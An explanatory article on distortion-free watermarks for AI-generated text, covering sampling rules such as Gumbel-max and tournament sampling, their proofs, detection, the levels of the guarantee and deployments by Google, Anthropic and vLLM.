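# What distortion-free watermarks for AI text guarantee and what they do not

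## What a text watermark is and where it is used

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of a language model. The company that runs the model uses a secret number, called the key, to create the pattern as the model writes. Anyone who holds the key can test whether a text probably came from that model. The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra words, and a reader without the key sees ordinary prose.

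There are other ways to trace machine-written text. A provider can store everything its model writes and search the store for matches, but this means keeping every user's conversations. A developer can also train a classifier to recognise the style of machine-written text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which presented Google DeepMind's watermark SynthID-Text, notes that such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark requires neither an archive nor a guess about style, but it interferes with how the model picks its words. Providers therefore want some assurance that this does no harm, which for the watermarks now in wide use is a mathematical guarantee.

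### How a model picks a word

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can reach 250,000 entries in current models, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Raschka's August 2026 lecture, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, gives two examples. After "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" had a probability of 99.9% and came up in 9,997 of 10,000 draws. After "The weather today is cold and", the choice is close to even between "gray" and "overcast".

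Users and operators can change the probabilities before the model draws a token. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At temperature zero the model always picks that token, so there is no random draw for this kind of watermark to use. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. According to the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, top_p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, and min_p drops every token whose probability is too low relative to that of the most likely one. The remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, form the next-token distribution that the guarantee refers to.

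### What the watermark changes

An ordinary sampler takes its random number from a generator and discards it after use. A watermarking sampler instead computes the number from the key and the last few tokens of the text (often four), which are called the keyed context. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same input. A sampling rule uses the output to choose the next token. A detection score measures how well a finished text fits the key.

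As a simplified example, suppose "gray" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and the rule is to write "gray" whenever the function's number is below 0.5. The function receives the key and the words "today is cold and" and returns 0.31, so the model writes "gray". Later, somebody with the key can feed in the same four words, get 0.31 again, and see that "gray" is the word the rule picks. One match does not show that the model wrote the text, since a human author would match half the time. But over 200 such choices, a human author would match about 100 times, give or take about 7, while the watermarked model would match all 200 times.

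Real sampling rules have to be more sophisticated than this, because the detector has neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. They use the key to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and they favor tokens with high scores. The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text, averages or adds them, and flags the text if the result passes a threshold. The provider sets the threshold based on the share of unwatermarked texts it is willing to flag by mistake. Researchers often use 1%.

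The amount of watermark evidence in a text depends on its length and its entropy, meaning how uncertain the model was about each next token. After "Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so it provides no evidence. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Better models may well be harder to watermark as a result.

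### Two families of watermark

*SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides watermarks that are added as the model writes into those that bias it towards a keyed set of tokens and those that only replace its randomness. People often confuse the two, but the distortion-free guarantee holds only for the second kind.

A green-list watermark biases the model's word choices. At each step the key splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the sampler raises the scores of the green ones. The detector counts the green tokens and tests whether there are too many. One plug-in for vLLM, *vllm sbw*, makes a quarter of the vocabulary green by default and adds 2.0 to each green token's raw score, which multiplies its odds against any red token by about 7.4. If the model gives one word a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, the first word rises to about 98.5% when it alone is green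 and falls to about 55% when only the alternative is green. Averaged over all possible keys, its probability drops to roughly 85%. The watermark therefore makes the model slightly less likely to write its most probable word, and no choice of key policy can correct this.

A distortion-free watermark keeps the probabilities the same and changes only the source of the random number. In the same example, the favourite still has exactly a 90% chance of being chosen, averaged over keys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. According to Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, OpenAI's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they worried that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark.

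The confusion between the families surfaced in August 2026, when the technology blogger John Gruber attacked Anthropic's new watermark for Claude, saying it adulterated the text. A commenter on Aaronson's post traced much of the complaint to a web page that demonstrates a green-list scheme, which Anthropic does not use. Aaronson replied that there was no "original" text for the watermark to spoil, because the model's output is always one sample from a probability distribution, and that a user cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones.

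For a single document, Aaronson is right. But the reply assumes that a good pseudorandom generator does not keep producing the same number. This kind of watermark must produce the same number whenever the key and the four tokens are the same, because otherwise the detector could not recompute it.

A distortion-free watermark guarantees that, on average over the key, each token is produced with exactly the probability that the model gave it. In the toy example, half of all possible keys lead from "today is cold and" to "gray" and the other half lead to "overcast", so the average is 50% for each word. But the provider draws one key and keeps it. Under that key, "gray" follows these four words every time and for every user, as long as the model rates the two words equally.

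The guarantee also comes in several strengths, and authors have used the same phrase for all of them. Dathathri and colleagues set out to end the muddle by defining the levels from weakest to strongest:

- The single-token guarantee covers one token.
- The single-response guarantee covers one whole response.
- The multi-response guarantee covers several responses together, which must then be as independent of one another as ordinary draws from the model.

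For their own experiments they chose the single-response level, which they say somewhat reduces diversity between responses. They did not go further because stronger levels can require more computation and make the watermark harder to detect.

### Who relies on the guarantee

Google was the first to use such a watermark at scale. Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. They report that Gemini has used the watermark since. Text that developers generate through the Gemini API also carries it, according to a respondent in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* on Google's developer forum. The respondent first said it did not, then corrected the answer after checking with the team.

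For two years, few companies besides Google watermarked AI text, but European law changed that. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to August 2, 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that providers had until December 2 to make older models comply. A Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out commitments for meeting this obligation. Anthropic and other large developers signed it in July 2026, and it has about 190 signatories.

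The law asks for marking methods that are "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust". Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, finds it hard to translate those four words into anything measurable. They describe the mark, and none of them obviously concerns the statistics of the text that carries it. The wording therefore gives a provider no reason to choose more independent responses over a more detectable watermark when the two conflict.

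Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to restrict it to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), dated August 14, describes the method as "a version of" SynthID-Text. KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026) describes an email telling customers that the watermark was due to reach the older models Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on November 3. By early December, the list of models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to nineteen, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the watermark covers text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

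Anthropic says its watermarking method has no "practical impact on the quality or content of Claude’s outputs" and that, to readers, a watermarked response is "indistinguishable from an unwatermarked one". It reports that internal testing showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. It also cites two results from Google's paper. Users gave watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses thumbs up and thumbs down at rates that did not differ significantly, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

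This is good evidence about one reader seeing one response. Neither of Google's tests could show whether ten people who ask the same question get suspiciously similar answers, because nobody in them compares ten watermarked answers with each other. Anthropic does not claim that separate responses stay independent, and its own example suggests why they might not. Claude may write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, "depending on the words that came before". When those words are the same, that source of variety is gone.

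The third deployment differs in that anyone who runs a model can use the watermark. Engineers from the French AI company Mistral and the software company Red Hat described it in a September 2026 post on vLLM's blog. Once an operator configures the watermark, it applies to every request that does not explicitly switch it off, so a developer who sends prompts to someone else's server may receive watermarked text without asking for it.

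OpenAI is notably missing from the companies that watermark text. Axios reported in August that its marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio, although Aaronson interprets the company's statements as a plan to watermark text too.

### What providers have published about their settings

A few settings determine which level of the guarantee a deployment meets. The length of the keyed context determines how often two pieces of text share one, and therefore share a pseudorandom number. A context history lists the keyed contexts already used, so that when one comes up again the sampler can skip the watermark and draw a fresh random number. The longer the provider keeps this list, the more text the guarantee covers. The number of keys determines how many responses share a key.

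| Watermark | Keyed context | Context history | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues | last 4 tokens | within one response | one |
| SynthID-Text as Google releases it to developers | 4 preceding tokens recommended | adjustable | developer's choice |
| Gemini as Google runs it | not published | not published | not published |
| Claude | "a few words" | not published | not published |
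| vLLM 0.30, default, as Guo and colleagues describe it | last 4 tokens of the response | within one response | one, with an optional mode that uses two |

vLLM is the only one of the three whose running configuration outsiders can inspect, and that is a large part of why researchers have measured its effects. For Gemini, the settings in the published experiments are a reasonable guess and no more than that.

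Even less is public about Claude. Anthropic refers to "the key" in the singular, which suggests but does not establish that all users share one key. Raschka's lecture describes the key as being combined with "the four previous words", a number that is consistent with Google's paper but appears in neither of Anthropic's two documents. In early December, Anthropic still promised on its support page to provide more detailed technical guidance "as it becomes available". Since the start of November, it has added a footnote there about older models that may lose the watermark when a developer changes the sampling settings, but nothing about context length, context history or the number of keys. Describing the method as a version of SynthID-Text does not show which guarantee it has, if any, because Dathathri and colleagues designed SynthID-Text to run at any of the three levels, and also in a mode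 that gives up the guarantee to make detection easier.

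## The guarantee for a single token

A sampling rule takes the model's probability p(x) for every token x and a seed from the pseudorandom function, and returns a token. To satisfy the single-token guarantee, it must return each token x with probability exactly p(x), averaged over the seeds, whatever the probabilities are. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) states the condition in this form.

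The proofs assume that each seed is a fresh random number, which is false when a context repeats, and that arithmetic is exact, which is only approximately true on a computer. They are otherwise sound, and short enough to give in full. In the examples below, the model is continuing "The weather today is cold and" and gives "gray" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2.

### Gumbel-max sampling

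Aaronson's rule uses the seed to give every token x its own number u(x) between 0 and 1. If all tokens were equally likely, the sampler could choose the one with the highest number, as Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. When the probabilities differ, the sampler must lower the numbers of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave the correct adjustment, which is to raise each u(x) to the power 1/p(x), where p(x) is the token's probability, and choose the token with the largest result.

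In the example the powers are 2 for "gray", about 3.3 for "overcast" and 5 for "windy". A higher power shrinks a number below 1 by more, so an unlikely token wins only if its number is close to 1. Three made-up keys show the rule at work:

| Key | u for gray, overcast, windy | After raising to the power 1/p | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.0003 | gray |
| B | 0.40, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.70, 0.03 | overcast |
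| C | 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.09, 0.48, 0.59 | windy |

Under key A, "overcast" has the highest number and still loses to "gray".

To see that the rule gets the proportions right, take logarithms. The token with the largest u(x)^(1/p(x)) is also the token with the smallest value of

T(x) = −ln u(x) / p(x).

T(x) can be thought of as the time at which token x's alarm clock goes off. The clock has not gone off by time t if u(x) is below e^(−p(x)t). Since u(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability e^(−p(x)t). T(x) is therefore an exponential waiting time with rate p(x).

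The sampler chooses the token whose clock goes off first. Token x is chosen at time t if its clock goes off then, which has probability density p(x)e^(−p(x)t), and no other clock has gone off yet, which has probability e^(−p(y)t) for each other token y. The product of these terms is p(x)e^(−t), because the probabilities of all the tokens sum to 1. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives p(x), as the guarantee requires.

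The name comes from an equivalent version of the rule, which adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this version.

### Inverse transform sampling

Inverse transform sampling needs only one keyed number per step. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. "Gray" takes up the line from 0 to 0.5, "overcast" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "windy" from 0.8 to 1. The sampler chooses the token whose stretch contains the keyed number, so 0.31 produces "gray", 0.62 produces "overcast", and 0.93 produces "windy".

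The guarantee holds because a uniform random number falls on a stretch with probability equal to the stretch's length, and the stretch for token x has length p(x).

This works for any order of the tokens, so Kuditipudi and colleagues arrange the vocabulary in a secret random order. The detector does not have the model's probabilities, so it cannot reconstruct the stretches. But low keyed numbers tend to produce tokens from early in the order, and high numbers tokens from late in it. The detector has both the order and the numbers, so it can test whether the tokens' positions correlate with the numbers. This signal is weaker than with the Gumbel-max rule, which needed only a third to a half as many tokens for similarly strong evidence in their experiments.

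### Tournament sampling

The tournament in SynthID-Text combines keyed numbers with ordinary randomness. In the simplest version, the sampler draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution as usual, and both may be the same token. The seed gives every token x in the vocabulary a score g(x), which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

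The winner's distribution for a given set of scores follows from a short calculation. When x meets y, x wins with probability [1 + g(x) − g(y)]/2. This comes to 1 if only x has a score of 1, to 0 if only y does, and to ½ if the scores are equal. The sampler can draw the pair in two orders, each with probability p(x)p(y), and the resulting factor of 2 cancels the division by 2. Adding up over all possible opponents y, including x itself, gives

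p′(x) = p(x) × [1 + g(x) − q],

where q is the sum of p(y)g(y) over all tokens y, or in other words the total probability of the tokens that score 1.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its own watermark on this formula and proves the guarantee from it. Over all keys, g(x) averages ½, and so does q, because it is a weighted average of such scores. The bracket therefore averages to 1, and p′(x) averages to p(x).

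With three tokens there are only eight possible sets of scores, so the whole average fits in a table:

| g for gray, overcast, windy | gray | overcast | windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
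| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Most individual keys change the probabilities a great deal, and only the average over all keys matches the model's original probabilities. Depending on the key, the probability of "windy" can be as high as 36% or as low as 4%.

A single round leaves a weak signal, so Dathathri and colleagues generally use thirty rounds. The winners of the first round meet in pairs in the second, where the seed gives every token a new score, and so on until one token is left. The two tokens in a second-round match come from separate first-round matches, so they are independent draws from p′. The same formula therefore applies with p′ in place of p. Averaging over the second round's scores gives back p′, and averaging that result over the first round's scores gives back p. This requires the scores in different rounds to be independent.

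A literal thirty-round tournament would start with 2^30 candidates, more than a billion, for every token. Feng and colleagues instead apply the formula thirty times to the whole distribution and then draw one token from the result, which is equivalent.

### Why there must be exactly two competitors

The tournament is unbiased because, averaged over keys, neither of two different tokens has an advantage, so every match is in effect a fair coin toss. Drawing two tokens independently and tossing a coin to decide which to keep gives the same distribution as drawing one token.

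This argument breaks down as soon as a third competitor joins the match. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, and the sampler draws three candidates. Half of all keys give A and B the same score, and then A wins with its proper probability of 0.8. A quarter of keys favour A, which then wins unless all three candidates are B, with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The remaining quarter favour B, and A wins only if all three candidates are A, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The average is

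½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.992 + ¼ × 0.512 = 0.776.

So A loses 2.4 percentage points. With two competitors, the favourable keys would raise A's probability to 0.96 and the unfavourable ones would lower it to 0.64, and the two changes of 0.16 would cancel.

The loss occurs because extra copies of a token raise its chance of winning by less than they should. If the candidates are A, A and B, then A should win two times in three. But when the scores differ, A wins only half the time, because B is as likely as A to have the higher score. The more likely token has more extra copies, so the bias always lowers its probability, as it does with a green-list watermark. The bias vanishes only when the two tokens are equally likely. A second round with three competitors would lower A's probability further, to about 0.763.

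SynthID-Text gives up the guarantee for easier detection when each match has three or more competitors, and the gain can be large. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments to hide a message in the text as well as to mark it. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of the method recovered 88.9% of the message bits from 250-token texts in a distortionary setting and 76.7% in a distortion-free one. Most of the paper's experiments use the distortionary setting.

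### What remains random under one key

Once the key and the context are fixed, Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling choose the next token deterministically. For an individual token, the Gumbel-max scheme therefore replaces all of the model's entropy with the output of a pseudorandom function, though Aaronson describes it in *Theory and AI Alignment* as replacing some of the entropy.

A tournament still draws its candidates at random, so it can return different tokens under the same key. *MirrorMark* (2026) counts this as an advantage over Aaronson's rule, because the text is more varied. The advantage is real, but it shrinks as the number of rounds grows. When two tokens are equally likely, two ordinary draws agree 50% of the time. Under the tournament formula, two draws that share a key and a context agree 56% of the time after one round, 61% after two and 65% after three, averaged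 over keys. After thirty rounds the figure is about 97%, which leaves little randomness in this example.

Dathathri and colleagues proved that a round with two competitors always makes agreement more likely on average, unless one token already has all the probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, showed that every distortion-free watermark has a similar effect, which follows from the guarantee itself. The model's distribution is the average of the distributions under the individual keys. Averaging spreads the probability out, so the model's distribution has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. The distributions under individual keys are therefore less random on average than the model's, except where the watermark changes nothing.

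### How the detector finds the watermark

This loss of randomness under a fixed key also makes detection possible. Each of the three rules makes the chosen token depend on the keyed numbers, and the detector measures that dependence.

For the Gumbel-max rule, the alarm clocks show how strong the tie is. The rates of all the clocks add up to 1, so the first one goes off after an average time of 1, whichever token it belongs to. Since T(x) is −ln u(x) divided by p(x), the chosen token's −ln u(x) must average p(x). In a text that somebody wrote without the key, −ln u(x) averages 1. Each watermarked token therefore contributes an average gap of 1 − p(x), as Kuditipudi and colleagues proved. If the model gave the token a probability of 20%, the gap is 0.8. If the model gave it 99.9%, the gap is 0.001. (The detector that Aaronson proposed adds up ln(1/(1 − u(x))) instead, and Kuditipudi and colleagues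 found that this works better in practice.)

For one round of the tournament, the detector counts how often the tokens in the text have a score of 1. In unwatermarked text the expected share is 50%. In watermarked text it depends on whether the two candidates were different. If they were, at least one of them scored 1 with probability ¾, and that one won. If they were the same token, there was no real contest and the probability stays at ½. The probability of drawing the same token twice is the sum of the squared probabilities, so Chen and colleagues give the expected share as

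¾ − ¼ × (sum of p(x)² over all tokens).

In the weather example, the sum is 0.38 and the share is 65.5%. After "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, and the share is 50.05%.

That difference greatly affects how much text the detector needs. Suppose the watermark uses one round and the threshold flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. A text made entirely of choices like the one about the weather would have a 50% chance of detection at about 56 tokens. A text made entirely of choices like "Berlin" would need about 5.4 million tokens for the same chance. As Aaronson described on AXRP, the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, but only with the logarithm of the required confidence. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the amount of text needed, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles it.

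More rounds provide more scores per token, but each round uses up some of the distribution's limited entropy, leaving less for the next. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 250-token texts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, going from twenty rounds to thirty raised the detection rate only from 88.2% to 88.4%, at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

Making each round weaker can improve detection. One version mixes 80% of the watermarked distribution with 20% of the distribution from before the round. Both parts average to the right probabilities, so the mixture does too. For 150-token texts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the detection rate from 75.1% to 79.7% with the Llama model and from 73.1% to 78.8% with a Mistral model.

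The detector can also allow for the decline by giving the early rounds more weight. Wang and colleagues found that this helped a little in the simpler version of their method and hurt in the other. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports almost no difference from an unweighted sum, especially at high temperatures.

A better sampling rule or score can improve detection somewhat, but none can compensate for a lack of entropy. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved this for every watermark that leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. If the model gives one token a probability near 1 at every step, it produces nearly the same text under every key. The text then carries almost no information about the key, so no detector can do much better than guessing.

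Their experiments show the effect in ordinary use. The average of 1 − p(x) over the tokens each model wrote was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, which both continued news articles, and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which was trained to follow instructions. With the first two, 35 tokens were enough for reliable detection even after random edits to 40–50% of them. With Alpaca, only about a quarter of the responses were detectable at the 1% level, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

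A green-list watermark did noticeably better on the same Alpaca prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this largely to the distortion, because pushing the model towards less likely tokens creates some of the uncertainty that detection needs. A distortion-free watermark can use only the uncertainty that is already there. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out coding as a task where watermarking is particularly hard, because the next token is so often close to certain.

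## From one token to a whole response

Suppose a response contains two choices between "gray" and "overcast", and the model gives each word a 50% probability both times. Ordinary sampling produces each of the four possible pairs 25% of the time. If a watermark uses the same seed for both choices, half of all keys lead to "gray" twice and the other half lead to "overcast" twice. Each word still has a 50% probability at each position, so the single-token guarantee holds. But the mixed pairs never occur, and the matching pairs occur twice as often as they should.

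*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a string of random bits that all use one seed. Each bit is a fair coin toss, but the string is always all zeros or all ones. A common measure of how far this is from independent tosses is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The distance is 0.5 for two bits with a shared seed and 0.998 for ten.

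For a whole response to be exact, each token must be exact and the seeds must be independent of one another. When a watermark computes each seed from the previous four tokens, the seeds are independent only if no run of four tokens repeats.

### How repeated contexts cause loops

Runs of four tokens do repeat in lists, tables, code, song refrains and any text that uses a long name more than once. With Gumbel-max sampling, a repeated context can start a loop. The sampler uses the same keyed numbers as before, so it picks the same token again unless the model's probabilities have changed enough to alter the result. If it picks the same token, that token and the three before it form another repeated context, so the sampler is likely to copy the next token too.

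Suppose a model generates a ten-token phrase twice, choosing between two tokens at each step. Their probabilities are 50% and 50% the first time and 60% and 40% the second. Ordinary sampling picks the same token half the time at each step, so the whole phrase repeats with a probability of about 0.1%. With Gumbel-max sampling, the choice amounts to comparing one keyed number with a threshold. The threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6, so only 10% of keys give a different token the second time, and all ten tokens repeat with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%.

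Language models also tend to give a phrase more probability once they have written it, which makes a loop harder to leave. Tournament sampling with thirty rounds is only slightly more likely to escape the loop.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the bias clearly noticeable for prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." In *TextSeal*, a paper on a Gumbel-max watermark from Meta, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) consider repeats rare once the context is at least three tokens long. Both views are plausible, because ordinary prose seldom repeats a four-token sequence, while a list can repeat one on every line.

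A longer context would make repeats even rarer, but it would also make the watermark more fragile. Replacing one token spoils the evidence from that token and from every later token whose context includes it. That is five tokens with a four-token context, and it would be twenty-one with a twenty-token context.

### The context history

SynthID-Text prevents loops with a context history, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced. For a single response, the algorithm of Dathathri and colleagues works as follows:

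1. Start with an empty list.
2. Before each new token, look up the last four tokens in the list.
3. If they are on it, draw the next token from the model's distribution with ordinary randomness.
4. If they are not, compute the seed from the key and the four tokens, run the tournament, and add the four tokens to the list.
5. Go back to step 2 until the model produces the token that ends the response.

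In the example with "gray" and "overcast", the key still determines the first choice, but an ordinary random draw determines the second. With a key that gives "gray" first, the pair is "gray, gray" half the time and "gray, overcast" the other half. Averaged over keys, each of the four pairs again has a 25% chance.

To prove the general case, fix any text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and consider the probability, averaged over keys, that the sampler writes exactly this text. Fixing the text also determines its contexts and which of them repeat. For a given key, let qᵢ be the probability that the sampler writes xᵢ after the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text under that key is the product of the qᵢ.

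At a repeated context, the sampler uses ordinary randomness, so qᵢ is the model's own probability whatever the key is. At a new context, qᵢ depends on the key only through the seed for that context. No two of the new contexts are the same, so their seeds are independent, and for independent quantities the average of a product equals the product of the averages:

average of (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) = (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × … × (average of qₙ).

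Each average on the right equals the model's probability for that token, by the single-token guarantee. Their product is the probability that the model itself would write the text, which is the single-response guarantee.

The equation fails without the history. For "gray, gray" with a shared seed, q₁ and q₂ are both 1 under half of the keys and both 0 under the other half, so the average of their product is ½, while the product of their averages is ¼.

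The proof also limits the distortion when a provider leaves the history out. Samplers with and without a history behave identically until the first repeated context. The total variation distance from the model's distribution of responses is therefore at most the probability that a response contains a repeated context. If 1% of a model's ordinary responses contain one, the distance is at most 0.01. This gives some support to Sander and colleagues' choice to leave the history out of most of their evaluations, but the limit is much weaker for a model that mostly writes code or tables, where contexts repeat more often.

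Independent seeds are an idealisation. Hu and colleagues show that the seeds can be exactly independent if the key is a table with a separately drawn seed for every possible context. For four-token contexts and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the table would need about 4 × 10²¹ entries. Real systems instead use a short key and a hash function (a 1,024-bit key and SHA-256 in Hu and colleagues' experiments). The guarantee then depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers in a reasonable time.

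The history reduces the evidence available to the detector, because a token that follows a repeated context carries no watermark. The detector can identify repeated contexts from the text alone, without a copy of the history, and it leaves the tokens after them out of the score. If somebody pastes only the second half of a response, the detector will miss some repeats whose first occurrence was in the first half. It then counts a few unwatermarked tokens, which weakens the evidence slightly.

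Sander and colleagues point out that a watermark with two keys would lose less. The sampler could use one key the first time a context appears and the other key the second time, so it would need ordinary randomness only from the third time on.

### A watermark with a length limit

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated contexts by using random numbers that don't depend on context. The provider and the detector share a long list of these numbers, and each token in a response uses the next entry. A response can repeat a phrase without reusing the same entries, because every position has its own number.

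The drawback is a limit on length. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that a response has exactly the model's distribution if it has no more tokens than the list has entries. For a longer response, their algorithm starts again from the beginning of the list, so distant tokens share numbers and the proof no longer applies. Wu and colleagues describe a variant that switches to ordinary sampling when the list runs out. This keeps the guarantee for a response of any length, but the tokens after the switch have no watermark.

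A provider could make the list longer, but detection would slow down. The sampler starts at a random place in the list, and users often copy only part of a response, so the detector has no fixed match between entries and tokens. It has to compare each block of text with every position in the list, which takes time proportional to the list's length. A longer list also makes an unwatermarked text more likely to match some position by accident. This second effect is mild, since Kuditipudi and colleagues show that the evidence grows exponentially with the length of the text and weakens only linearly with the length of the list.

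### What "distortion-free" means in different papers

Researchers have given the levels of the guarantee several sets of names:

| Work | One token | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | single-token non-distortion | single-sequence non-distortion | K-sequence non-distortion |
| Wu and colleagues | step-wise distortion-free | weakly distortion-free | strongly distortion-free |
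| Hu and colleagues | unbiased reweighting | one-shot undetectable | n-shot undetectable |
| Guo and colleagues | unbiased decoder | K-sample distortion-free, K = 1 | K-sample distortion-free, K of 2 or more |

The definitions in the last column differ in which prompts and how many responses they cover. The definitions from Hu and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues cover several responses to the same prompt, while SynthID-Text's algorithm handles a stream of prompts that may all be different. Wu and colleagues require any number of responses to be independent. The other three definitions fix a number, so a guarantee for ten responses does not cover an eleventh. Hu and colleagues use "undetectable" to mean exact equality on average over keys, which differs from the term's meaning in cryptography.

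In SynthID-Text, K is also the number of responses for which the provider keeps the context history. The algorithm above is the case K = 1. Guo and colleagues stated in November 2026 that deployed configurations guarantee nothing beyond K = 1.

Researchers label the same watermark differently. Kuditipudi and colleagues write that Aaronson's scheme is not distortion-free, while Wu and colleagues class it as weakly distortion-free. Sander and colleagues call Gumbel-max sampling distortion-free, specifying that they mean at the single-token level. None of them has made a mathematical error. Wu and colleagues assume that the sampler keeps a context history during each response, and Kuditipudi and colleagues do not. Hu and colleagues note that Aaronson's own description includes nothing like a context history.

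The unqualified phrase still often refers to one response only. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, present a watermark that works mainly on images. The software generates several candidate images and uses a secret key to choose which one to return. Their theorem on distortion-freeness states that for every prompt,

average over keys of P_key(output | prompt) = P(output | prompt),

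where P is the original model's distribution and P_key is the distribution with the watermark under a given key. The equation is about one output. A watermark that returned the same image every time anybody entered a given prompt would satisfy it, as long as different keys led to different images in the right proportions.

Yossef and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not require any fixed key to preserve the distribution. Because providers typically reuse one key, they measured the effect of doing so. With 60 images for each of 60 prompts, their watermark reduced a standard diversity score by 0.5% to 1.2%, depending on the settings. Two earlier image watermarks reduced it by 9.1% and 13.2%. The small loss is a useful experimental result about their method, but it does not follow from the theorem.

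### What the quality studies tested

Under the single-response guarantee, one response has exactly the model's distribution. Any score that depends on one response, such as a user's rating, a benchmark result or a count of spelling mistakes, must therefore have the same average with and without the watermark. Hu and colleagues call this property downstream invariance, and researchers can check it.

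In the researchers' own tests of English-to-Romanian translation, the unwatermarked model scored 21.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. With two distortion-free watermarks, it scored 21.7 and 21.8. A green-list watermark that added 2.0 to the raw scores of green tokens lowered BLEU to 19.5.

The largest test is the Gemini experiment by Dathathri and colleagues. Google sent a random share of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark, which produced about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

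This result is a little weaker than the headline number suggests. Dathathri and colleagues calculated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all the thumbs that users gave, so the two rates add up to 100% and, apart from rounding, their differences are a single finding. The precision also depends on the number of ratings, which the paper does not give. That number is probably far below 20 million, since most people do not rate most answers. Even so, a watermark that noticeably damaged Gemini's answers would very likely have shown up in the ratings.

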